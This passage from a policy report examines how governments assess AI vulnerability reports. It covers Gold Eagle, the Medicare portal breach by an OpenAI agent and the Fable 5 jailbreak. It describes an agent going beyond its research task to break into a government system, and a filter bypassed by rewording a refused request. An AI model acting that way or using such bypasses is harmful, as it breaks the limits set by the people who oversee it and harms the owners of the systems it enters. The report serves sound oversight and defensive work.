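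Anyone can submit a report through VINCE, a web platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute operates with the government. According to the law firm Steptoe, reporters can stay anonymous or leave contact details to join the discussions with vendors, and VINCE later publishes reported flaws and suggested fixes. Anonymity may encourage employees to report something their employer would prefer to hide. It also means staff may never learn of a reporter's interests, though this matters less for software flaws, which staff can usually confirm by testing.

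In August, CISA and the Treasury added software to handle AI-generated reports in bulk. It takes in submissions, checks them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Reports that meet CISA's disclosure requirements become cases in VINCE, where CISA coordinates the fix. People with ordinary reports still use VINCE directly. Organisations under active attack should use the existing incident channels, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. CISA scheduled a new version of VINCE, called VINCE-NT, for 17 September. In a notice from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, CISA said it would accept reports only through VINCE-NT after 17 November.

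Gold Eagle appears to handle only software flaws. CISA, the White House and the law firms that analysed the programme all describe it as a system for software vulnerabilities, including those that AI models discover, and their descriptions do not mention jailbreaks. Its procedures would also suit jailbreaks poorly. Only the developer can fix a jailbreak, so there is no patch to distribute to thousands of operators, and publishing the technique would spread it.

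The Amazon report contained both a jailbreak and a list of flaws in ordinary software. Gold Eagle could have accepted the list, though its duplicate check would probably have removed the flaws if Anthropic was right that they were minor and already known. But it would have had no way to handle the claim that worried the White House, that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards.

Security experts doubt that Gold Eagle will do even its intended job as well as the government promised. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said it would allow coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before". *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered such promises overblown, although they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Alex Stamos, who organised the June letter against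 the Fable 5 order, raised staffing at CISA as a concern. Practitioners cited in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) argued that organisations struggle more with fixing flaws than with finding them, and that outsiders cannot see how the programme ranks severity. Moussouris also asked whether the clearinghouse would close the process gaps that recent incidents had exposed.

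SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not named the agency responsible for daily operations or explained how it would protect sensitive data. CISA later issued guidance explaining how reports move into VINCE, which addressed some of these gaps. Gold Eagle still cannot make a company fix anything, because its role is to coordinate.

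Companies also needed to know whether the law would protect them when they shared information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and from regulatory enforcement when they share information about cyber threats. A senior official said the act made Gold Eagle possible, according to The Record. But it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and Mondaq's analysis advised companies to seek contractual protection in case it lapsed. Companies that fear liability tend to share less information, and share it later, so the expiry date could affect the quality of reports as well as their number.

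### A standing process for jailbreaks

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS had proposed that CAISI and the NSA jointly run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. Staff would reproduce a newly reported jailbreak and variations of it, and try it on other companies' models to see how far the problem extends. They would then assess its severity on a published set of axes, share the result across the government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the security risk. CAISI and the NSA would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

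CNAS argues that such a process would leave the decisions to officials but give them a reliable account of the threat. In June, staff would also have tried the technique on other models and learned whether those models could already do the same thing, which was the question that divided the two sides. The monthly meetings would also make officials less likely to treat a single jailbreak as a scandal, because they would regularly hear that testers find jailbreaks in every model.

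CNAS does not estimate how many specialists the desk would need or explain how it would get access to models whose developers refuse to cooperate. The NSA's involvement may also discourage some people from reporting. The agency breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones, so it could use the techniques they send. According to Herrera and Nolan, it was also pressing for emergency controls on Anthropic before Fable 5's release. A desk run by CAISI alone would avoid both objections but would lose the NSA's knowledge of how real attackers work.

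The NIST workshop covered all kinds of incidents, including agents acting without authorisation, and its participants identified gaps that would affect any such desk. Ordinary security monitoring covers networks, devices and user accounts, and may miss changes in a model's behaviour, an agent's unauthorised actions or a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The records needed to explain an incident may also belong to a cloud provider, a reseller or the model's developer rather than to the affected organisation. Participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, commitments to supply evidence and requirements for vendors to report incidents. A government department can demand these terms the next time it buys an AI product, without waiting for Congress.

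NIST plans to act on several of these points. It will update SP 800-61, its guide to handling computer security incidents, to cover AI, possibly including harm from misuse or malfunction without a break-in. It also plans a standing group on AI incident management and a separate task group on monitoring and containing AI agents. These are plans for guidance, which will help agencies that choose to follow it but will not provide staff to take reports.

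### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent that broke into the Australian portal to research medical spending. The agent was an internal model without the safeguards OpenAI normally puts on its public products. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare statistics service that Services Australia runs. There it found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password, and retrieved non-public files. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) called the breach possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

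Most of the timeline comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarised them. The documents use Australian time, so they date the break-in to 19 June, while most other accounts date it to 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal |
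| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally by this date |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Security staff find the email during their daily check |
| 14 September | They begin to test whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it and notify the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and intelligence agency |
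| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

The 22 September entry comes from the Guardian, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which is a less reliable source than the tabled documents.

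OpenAI took almost two months to notice the break-in, and found it only because the Hugging Face incident in July had led it to review past training and evaluation runs. It waited another four weeks to tell Australia. It later said it had meant to give agencies a full account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On 22 July, after the Hugging Face breach and seven weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, Moussouris had written that AI companies needed to be able to warn affected parties, ideally before an AI harms them.

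The email itself was fairly useful. OpenAI named the affected page, described how the model had got in and what it had read, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It also said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information. That assurance rests on OpenAI's own review. Services Australia's first checks confirmed only that the flaw existed.

The government's delays were shorter but easier to avoid. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security operations centre, but staff checked the inbox for public reports only once a day, and OpenAI's email sat there for almost 36 hours. The team then sensibly confirmed the flaw before raising the alarm. It could have accepted OpenAI's offer of evidence the same afternoon, but if the Guardian's date is right, it did not contact the company for another eleven days. If it had told ministers about the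 unconfirmed report on 11 September, they would have had eight more days to prepare. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready.

Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon opened with an apology and said the company should have handled its responsibilities better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He explained that staff had looked for technical contacts because they saw the matter as a technical one. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he told the committee the company should,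 in retrospect, have gone directly to ministers. Most worryingly, he agreed that the breach might not have come to light without an email from OpenAI, the company that caused it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests and triggers an alarm if they use the internet in ways they should not. He said the company is also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, and will notify affected parties at once even if it does not fully understand what happened. As evidence that this works, he cited a case in which an agent got into a New South Wales government system and OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is one incident, from the weeks when the company was under the most scrutiny.

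Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI would support a legal duty to report such breaches, because it would set clear expectations. The Australian government was considering tighter rules, and Information Age expects the affair to strengthen the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Judging by the Medicare case, the deadline in such a law should run from the moment a developer has good reason to suspect a breach, and developers should be able to send an incomplete report and add to it later, because OpenAI spent its four weeks trying to finish its investigation before reporting. The law should also name an office that receives reports at any hour and must tell ministers.

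A duty to notify would also make it harder for a developer to choose which incidents to mention. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the complaint alleges that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper's account of an NBC News report. This is only an allegation, and the larger figure may include minor events that no sensible law would require anyone to publish.

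## How officials without technical training read a report

Officials who cannot test an AI vulnerability report have to judge it by things they can understand, such as the name of the company that sent it or the word "jailbreak". These clues are often useful, but they can make a vulnerability look much worse than it is or make a serious one look harmless. Officials can expose each of the mistakes below by asking a question, and they need no technical training to ask it or follow the answer.

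### Mistakes that exaggerate the danger

Getting past a model's filter isn't necessarily dangerous. Officials may assume it is because developers themselves present filters as the barrier between the public and a model's dangerous abilities. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks described Fable 5's guardrails as what separated it from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, which implies that anyone who gets past the guardrails has those abilities. But Fable 5's filter also blocked many harmless requests on purpose, and a narrow jailbreak opens only one or a few kinds of request. An official should ask what the model produced and what a stranger could do with it.

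The difficulty of a jailbreak is easy to misread. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read the Amazon report, wrote that the jailbreak was simple and involved code with known flaws, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reports that Anthropic's staff also told officials it was relatively simple. The staff apparently meant this as reassurance, but a non-specialist could reasonably find it worrying, because more people can repeat a simple technique, though what they would gain depends on its output.

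Finding a vulnerability is only the first step in an attack, though officials without technical training may take a report that an AI system found vulnerabilities as proof that the system is a weapon. Attackers must then work out whether the flaw is exploitable, write code that exploits it, and reach a computer that runs the faulty software. Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at CISA, said in October 2026 that he needs "to see proof" before he tells anyone to act, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. He added that most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored, and urged agencies to concentrate on systems connected to the internet and on flaws that someone has shown to be exploitable.

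Gazlay also gave an example that supports the more worried officials. His team used a leading AI model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only disrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run commands on the machine remotely. Anthropic's description of the flaws in the Amazon report as "minor" therefore doesn't fully answer the concern, since a capable model might make them more serious. The useful questions are whether anyone has exploited the flaw, on what kind of system, and how much of that work the model did.

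A minister who can't check a finding can still check who sent it, and may believe it because it came from a trusted company. Amazon's credentials were strong, but it was also Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that Amazon had pledged up to $20 billion in further investment if Anthropic met commercial milestones, and that Anthropic had committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over a decade. Amazon is less likely to have had a commercial motive for raising the alarm if the administration had asked it for feedback, as Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* reports, citing Politico.

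All of this bears on whether Amazon was honest. An honest and competent company can correctly report that a bypass works and still misjudge how much it matters, which was mostly what the argument in June was about.

Officials should also ask which parts of a claim the government's own experts checked themselves and which they took on trust. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* cites a Politico report that Bessent and Cairncross told Anthropic the NSA had verified the jailbreak, and took this as "proof" that the model should come down. If so, government specialists examined the finding before the order, and the officials had better grounds than many of their critics assumed. The account leaves out what the NSA tested. The agency may have confirmed only that the technique worked, or also that the output went beyond what other public models could produce. Only the second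 result would show that withdrawing Fable 5 protected anyone.

Officials without technical training may reason that if a developer, who knows its model best, has called it dangerous, any gap in its safeguards must be serious. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Amodei said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death", The Decoder reports. Officials who had believed the company for months had some reason to be suspicious when it called this jailbreak minor.

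The warnings described the unrestricted model at its most capable, but a particular jailbreak may release very little of that capability. So an official should go through the developer's list of feared abilities and ask which ones the tester obtained. Anthropic says Amazon's testers obtained a few simple flaws that were already known, far short of severe vulnerabilities in every major browser. Officials could have checked that account against Amazon's transcript, or asked someone qualified to do it.

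### When no harm is visible

An official can also conclude that there is no harm because nobody has seen any. This is often a sensible guess, since most reports never lead to an attack. Acting on a report takes money and goodwill, while waiting appears to have no downside. Staff who have sorted through hundreds of unimportant reports will expect the next one to be unimportant too, and Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws, is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases.

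A lack of reported harm is reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed the harm. Suppose officials believe there is a 20 percent chance that somebody has already misused a jailbreak. If the developer's monitoring catches nine in ten cases of misuse and has found none, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If it catches only one in ten and has found none, the chance falls to about 18 percent, so the officials have learned almost nothing. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to real cases.

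For almost twelve weeks after Australia's Medicare breach, an official there could have truthfully said that there was no sign of an AI agent getting into the portal.

Fable 5 had been public for three days when Anthropic said it had received no report of a jailbreak that led to harm. Even if true, this was weak evidence of safety. Successful attackers try to stay hidden, and someone who gets a list of flaws today may not use it for months. Anthropic also kept customer data for only 30 days, so a search that starts six weeks after a suspicious conversation may come too late.

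An official can ask who would have seen any misuse, and whether they have looked for it. If nobody has looked, the developer should preserve its logs, search them for the reported technique and state which dates the search covered. This takes little effort and doesn't require taking the model offline.

### Experiments with national security officials

Researchers have tested how officials handle uncertain warnings, though only outside AI. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with 407 national security officials at two US military education programmes and with 3,017 people recruited online. Most of the officials were American military officers of about colonel rank, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

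In the first experiment, participants read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local security forces. The researchers randomly assigned them to see intelligence estimates either in words, such as "likely", or in numbers, such as 65 percent. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported the action and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

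The results suggest that putting numbers on a guess makes leaders less likely to act on it. Many intelligence professionals had worried that numbers would make the guess look scientific and encourage leaders to act.

| Group | Support for acting | Support for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 199 officials, one hostage rescue case | 5.33 with words, 4.52 with numbers | 3.14 with words, 4.11 with numbers |
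| 208 officials, three cases | 0.10 lower with numbers, which could easily be chance | Higher with numbers |
| Online respondents, three cases | 0.45 lower with numbers | Higher with numbers |

The large effect among officials therefore comes mainly from one hostage scenario. It also may not apply to AI in the same way. In the experiment, acting was riskier than waiting. An official with a jailbreak report may see withdrawing the model as the cautious choice, so numbers might make a shutdown either more or less likely. The greater interest in gathering information seems more likely to apply to AI, although the participants were answering a survey without the pressure of a chief executive arguing with them by telephone.

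Numbers also prevent misunderstandings. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that a plan to invade Cuba had about a 30 percent chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Agencies that insist on words can choose clearer ones. Ho, Budescu and colleagues found in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017) that people understood word lists built from evidence better than the lists that the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence use.

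Experts who state their estimates as numbers may still disagree, but a leader can see by how much. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was there at 60 percent and other analysts put it at 40 percent, according to a radio interview published by KUNC (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation".

In their second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked participants to estimate probabilities themselves, and found that using numbers magnified overconfidence, especially among people whose estimates were already poor. Estimating a probability is harder than reading one, so the staff who write a brief may need more practice with probabilities than the minister who reads it.

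*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) measured that overconfidence on a larger scale, using more than 60,000 estimates from 1,894 officials in over forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

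Friedman scored each estimate by the squared difference between the official's probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. The average official scored 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" to every question. Spending two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average slightly, from 0.291 to 0.274.

Officials also found it easier to believe a claim they were given than to imagine why it might be false. For some questions, half the officials estimated the chance that, for example, ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two averages should add up to no more than 100 percent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110. An AI vulnerability report likewise presents officials with one claim. But officials were overconfident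 in their doubts too. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance of being true were true 32 percent of the time.

One remedy is to consider several explanations at once. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but it was using them for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that the analysts may have made this mistake more easily because they asked only how likely a nuclear programme was. A list of software flaws also has at least two explanations, because an attacker and a maintenance engineer might both want it.

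Participants answered quickly, without staff or sources, and a slower official process may correct some of their errors or overcorrect them. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that they were underconfident. The experiments did not measure how well officials understand AI, so they do not show whether a minister who knows what a jailbreak is would decide better. Cyber crisis exercises could come closer to real conditions, since ministers would have to decide as a group under pressure. But Friedman warns that researchers would struggle to vary one condition at a time in a wargame, and would need very many judgements to measure accuracy.

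### Blame

Officials might act on weak evidence out of fear of blame as well as overconfidence. If a minister leaves a model online after a warning and someone then uses it to attack a hospital, investigators will ask for the warning first. If the minister shuts down a harmless model, customers will complain, but nobody can prove that an attack would not have happened. A missed attack is therefore likely to bring much more blame than a needless shutdown. The same fear gives officials a reason to do nothing when there is no written warning or when the harm would be hard to notice.

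Some of what happened in June 2026 fits this explanation. The Commerce Department issued its order about a day after Amazon's call. NDTV reports that a senior official said afterwards that "our hands were tied", and Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Both remarks put the responsibility on Anthropic. But officials who sincerely believed they had no alternative would have talked the same way, so the remarks don't show that blame was the motive.

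Other facts fit less well. The Spokesman-Review reported that officials had already been considering sanctions for weeks because of the dispute over access to Mythos. One official explained the order to Axios as a matter of broken trust, saying of Anthropic, "They screwed us," and added that people who had argued for giving the company a chance now had doubts.

The two explanations also predict different treatment of other companies. An official who mainly feared blame for an attack should have worried about every comparable model, especially since Amazon's chief executive had told Bessent that he was concerned about all developers' leading models. But Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities, which is easier to explain by distrust of Anthropic. Officials' answer was that no other model had reached the level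 of Mythos. Later that month they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so their caution soon extended beyond Anthropic.

The shutdown also drew plenty of criticism. One official told the Washington Post that Lutnick, whose department had issued the order, was already presenting himself as Anthropic's friend and trying to save an innovative American company. He would have had little reason to do so if a needless shutdown did no political damage.

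Fear of blame may explain why officials moved so fast on 12 June, but the quarrel over Mythos better explains why they used export controls and why they used them against Anthropic. Messages between the officials would be better evidence of their motives than their public statements, and so would the government's response to an equally serious report about a company it trusts.

A written threshold for action would weaken the incentive, because an official who followed it could defend the decision whatever the outcome. The executive order of 2 June called for such a threshold, but agencies had almost certainly not finished it ten days later, as Forecast International points out.

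### The same report, written twice

The way staff write up a report can encourage or prevent most of these mistakes. Suppose that a cloud company tells a government that it has jailbroken Model K, an invented system that went on sale nine days ago. A hurried aide might send the minister this:

> Researchers at a leading technology company have broken through the safety controls on Model K, one of the most powerful AI systems in the world, and then used it to find nine security holes in software that 400 hospitals rely on. Model K's maker has warned that such a system could be used to attack essential services. Anyone with a credit card can buy access, and an attack on our hospitals could come at any time.

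Everything in the paragraph is true of the invented case except the last sentence, which is a guess. It encourages all four of the mistakes that exaggerate danger. A half-page brief on the same facts could look like this:

| Item | Brief to the minister |
|---|---|
| Claim | A cloud company got past Model K's safeguards and had it list nine flaws in a scheduling program that 400 hospitals use. The company sells a rival model. |
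| Evidence | Our technical staff have the full transcript and repeated the result in 6 of 10 attempts. Model K listed the flaws but did not write code to exploit them. |
| Baseline | Two older public models found eight of the nine flaws without a jailbreak. |
| Confidence | 75 percent: Model K gives attackers nothing that older models do not. 20 percent: the ninth flaw is new and serious. 5 percent: the technique unlocks much more than the company tried. One of our five analysts puts the chance that the ninth flaw is new and serious at 45 percent. |
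| Unknowns | Can anyone exploit the ninth flaw? We expect an answer by 6 p.m. tomorrow. Has anyone else used the technique? The developer has searched two of the nine days of logs and found nothing so far. |
| Options | (1) Leave Model K online while the developer improves its filter. (2) Ask the developer to block all cybersecurity requests until tomorrow's result. (3) Order the developer to withdraw Model K. Under every option, we will warn the maker of the hospital software today. |

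The brief is calmer, but it contains worrying facts that the paragraph left out. One flaw may be new, one analyst thinks it probably matters more than the others do, and the developer has searched only two days of logs. A minister inclined to do nothing would learn from the brief that nobody yet knows whether someone has misused the technique. The hospital software needs attention whatever happens to Model K, and a minister who had read only the paragraph might have withdrawn the model and left the software's flaw in place.

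A minister should treat the percentages as the analysts' judgements, not as measurements. They still show how much weight the staff put on each explanation, and they let the minister ask the dissenting analyst for reasons. None of the experiments tested a brief in this form, so the case for it is inferred from their findings on numbers, overconfidence and single explanations.

Such a brief takes hours to prepare, compared with a few minutes for the alarming paragraph. If the minister needs something sooner, staff should keep all six rows and write "not yet done" where a check is missing. A baseline row marked this way shows that nobody has compared Model K with older models, a gap the minister could easily miss in a fluent paragraph.

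## Testing whether the claim is true

The invented brief on Model K could be short because technical staff had already rerun the jailbreak and given the same software to two older models. To test a real report, staff obtain the transcript, reproduce the result on the same model, measure how often the method works, and try it on other targets. They also run the same task on weaker and public models and ask a practitioner whether the output would help an attacker.

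A report can pass the early checks and fail the later ones, as may have happened in June 2026. Officials reportedly said that government specialists had confirmed the Fable 5 bypass, while Anthropic said that other models could do the same work without a bypass, and both statements could be true.

### Reproducing the result

Staff start from the full transcript rather than a summary, because a summary such as "the model wrote attack scripts" might describe one request and one answer, or an afternoon in which an expert kept correcting the model's mistakes.

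Staff then repeat the exchange on the same version of the model, with the same tools and filters. The first attempts should copy the original exactly, since a failure after several changes could have several causes. Staff should also use an ordinary customer's account, because a partner's account may come with wider permissions. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon was one of the first companies to get Mythos, so staff would want to confirm that Amazon's researchers got their result from the public product.

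One success shows that the behaviour is possible, but staff need many tries to learn how often it happens. If the technique works in a fraction *p* of tries, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly rule out a rate if it would produce such a run of failures less than 5 percent of the time, so the highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For large *n*, that rate is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. After sixty failures in a row, staff therefore still cannot rule out a true rate of about 5 percent.

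| Tries, all failures | Highest true rate still plausible | Chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at least once at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost certain |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A reported technique can be real even if it fails sixty times in testing, though a busy official might take those failures as evidence that the report is false. A technique that works 3 percent of the time has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05, so a patient attacker could use it almost whenever they wanted. A government tester who stops after ten tries has a 74 percent chance of never seeing it work.

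These figures assume that the tries are independent, which they often aren't. Sending one prompt sixty times in an afternoon mostly tests that prompt under that afternoon's conditions, so staff should vary the wording, the time and the account. The developer's monitoring also affects an attacker's chances. If a technique works 3 percent of the time and each failed try has a 2 percent chance of getting the account closed, the attacker has about a 61 percent chance of succeeding before losing the account. If each failed try has a 10 percent chance of getting it closed, the attacker's chance falls to about 24 percent, although the attacker can open another account.

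A low success rate also matters less if the attacker can recognise a success. A criminal can test code by running it and easily discard 97 failures. Someone who asks for a chemical recipe and gets 100 different answers may have no safe way to tell which one is right.

Small samples are just as imprecise when the technique works. The staff in the Model K example repeated the result in 6 of 10 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. That result is enough to show that the claim is true, but not enough to compare Model K with another model on which the technique worked in 4 of 10 attempts.

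### Trying other targets

Next, staff keep the technique fixed and change the task. For a report about software flaws, they try other programs, programming languages and types of flaw, and then later steps in an attack, such as writing code that exploits the flaw. This shows whether the technique works for one kind of request or many.

The choice of targets affects what a success means. A model may have read about a publicly known flaw during training, so it can "find" the flaw by remembering it. Testers can avoid this problem by planting flaws in new code. Because they know which flaws they planted, they can also count the ones the model missed and the false alarms it raised. But people tend to plant recognisable flaws, so staff also need hard targets, such as complex flaws that only top specialists or the strongest models can find.

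The rule of three applies here too. If a technique fails on 20 new kinds of task, it could still work on about 14 percent of the remaining kinds. The true uncertainty is larger because staff chose the 20 themselves instead of sampling at random.

### The baseline comparison

A baseline comparison tests whether the reported ability is new. Staff give the same task to weaker models, public models from other companies and ordinary security tools, and see how far those get. The difference is the uplift, or what a person can do with the AI system but not with tools they already have. Anthropic's baseline for cyber jailbreaks includes scanners, fuzzers (programs that feed unexpected input to software until something breaks), published exploit kits and comparable AI models.

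The baseline changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it that month would have given attackers something no other tool offered, but one that found it today would give them nothing new because every scanner detects it. Staff should therefore date their comparison and repeat it if the decision is delayed.

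A fair comparison gives every model the same number of tries and the same amount of human help, and records how often each one succeeds. Suppose Model A finds a flaw in half of its tries and Model B in one out of 50. Both models "can find" the flaw, but an attacker would need about two tries with Model A and about 50 with Model B, and would have to check the answer each time. Anthropic makes the related point that if a technique produces many outputs and only an expert can pick out the good ones, the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

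Staff should then ask a practitioner to judge the output, either someone who breaks into systems for a living, with the owners' permission, or someone who has investigated real attacks. Staff should hide which model produced each answer and ask what the practitioner would do next with it and how long the same work would take without it. Two practitioners who answer separately in writing are better than one, because specialists disagree about these judgments.

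### What the Amazon report contained

Amazon has not published its report, so outsiders depend mainly on an account by Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability specialist. Anthropic gave her the report, and she described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to look for security problems in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but it supplied repairs after the researchers reworded the request. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

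Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work and not a bypass. The weakness in that view, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Fix this code*, is that a model must find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to locate flaws. The evidence that Fable 5 refused one version of the request and accepted another also suggests that the researchers did get past a filter. Moussouris's answer is stronger on the separate question of what they obtained by getting past it.

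Sources who spoke to Axios described a more alarming document, in which Amazon showed how to reach "portions" of Mythos that threatened national security. Moussouris's description doesn't match this, since she describes neither a new flaw nor an attack on a live system. However, a reader who regards Mythos's whole ability to find flaws as the threat could describe the same document either way.

On 12 June Anthropic wrote that the technique had identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Producing exploit code is more serious than finding flaws, and a government that had read only the first statement would have had reason to feel misled. The second statement may not conflict with Moussouris's account, because a script that checks a repair often works by attempting the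 exploit. "Known" is also a poor description of the planted flaws, since only the people who planted them knew about them.

Moussouris is more independent than Anthropic, although the company chose her. She says it isn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. TechSpot reports that Alex Stamos, who says he also reviewed the research, agreed with Anthropic. Moussouris and Stamos both campaigned against the order. They may have done so because of their conclusions about the research, so their campaigning doesn't discredit those conclusions, but no assessment by an expert who supported the government is public. Moussouris reviewed the transcript and the practitioner's judgement, but she doesn't describe running the tests herself.

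### Anthropic's tests on other models

Anthropic published a baseline comparison and reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For the exploit demonstration, it names eight models, all of which succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

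This is good evidence about the particular output in the report, if Anthropic ran the tests properly. Including a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, makes the argument stronger than a comparison with GPT-5.5 alone. A government could in principle restrict GPT-5.5 as well, but it could not withdraw a model that people have already copied.

Still, Anthropic is an interested party, and it didn't report success rates, the number of tries or how much the testers helped. "Could identify" might mean every time or once in 50 tries. The public can't repeat the comparison exactly without the planted code and the prompts.

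Another weakness of the comparison is that a test every model passes is too easy to show which model is stronger. Anthropic's results show that ordinary models could do Amazon's tasks, but not what the same technique would have got Fable 5 to do with flaws that ordinary models miss. Anthropic's post of 30 June gives no results for such flaws. Its statement that the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability may rest on tests the post doesn't describe, or only on the Amazon report.

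### What CAISI and the NSA are said to have found

Two government bodies reportedly examined the matter, and neither has publicly stated its findings in its own name in any of the accounts.

Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the improvement and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Even if that is accurate, it is a judgement about the safeguards as a whole, which could be strong and still have a vulnerability. Anthropic doesn't claim that CAISI repeated the comparison with other models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls the day Anthropic published that statement, but by then it had also obtained a new filter and several promises, so the decision doesn't show whether CAISI's judgement, the filter or the promises satisfied officials.

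eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that the White House asked the NSA to audit Amazon's findings and acted after the agency concluded that the guardrails could be "stripped away". Digital Today, a South Korean news site, also reports that the NSA reviewed the findings and that the administration then judged the evidence sufficient. Both accounts are secondhand, and both place the review before the order.

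Evidence that the technique worked on much more dangerous requests, if the NSA found any, would rebut most of Anthropic's case. But it would then be odd that the government later let Fable 5 return with a filter aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Officials may also have had classified reasons that they couldn't explain. On the public evidence, the NSA more probably confirmed that the technique worked but didn't make the comparison with other models, though nobody outside the government can check this.

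No formal procedure required that comparison either. According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one.

| Finding | Whose account | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
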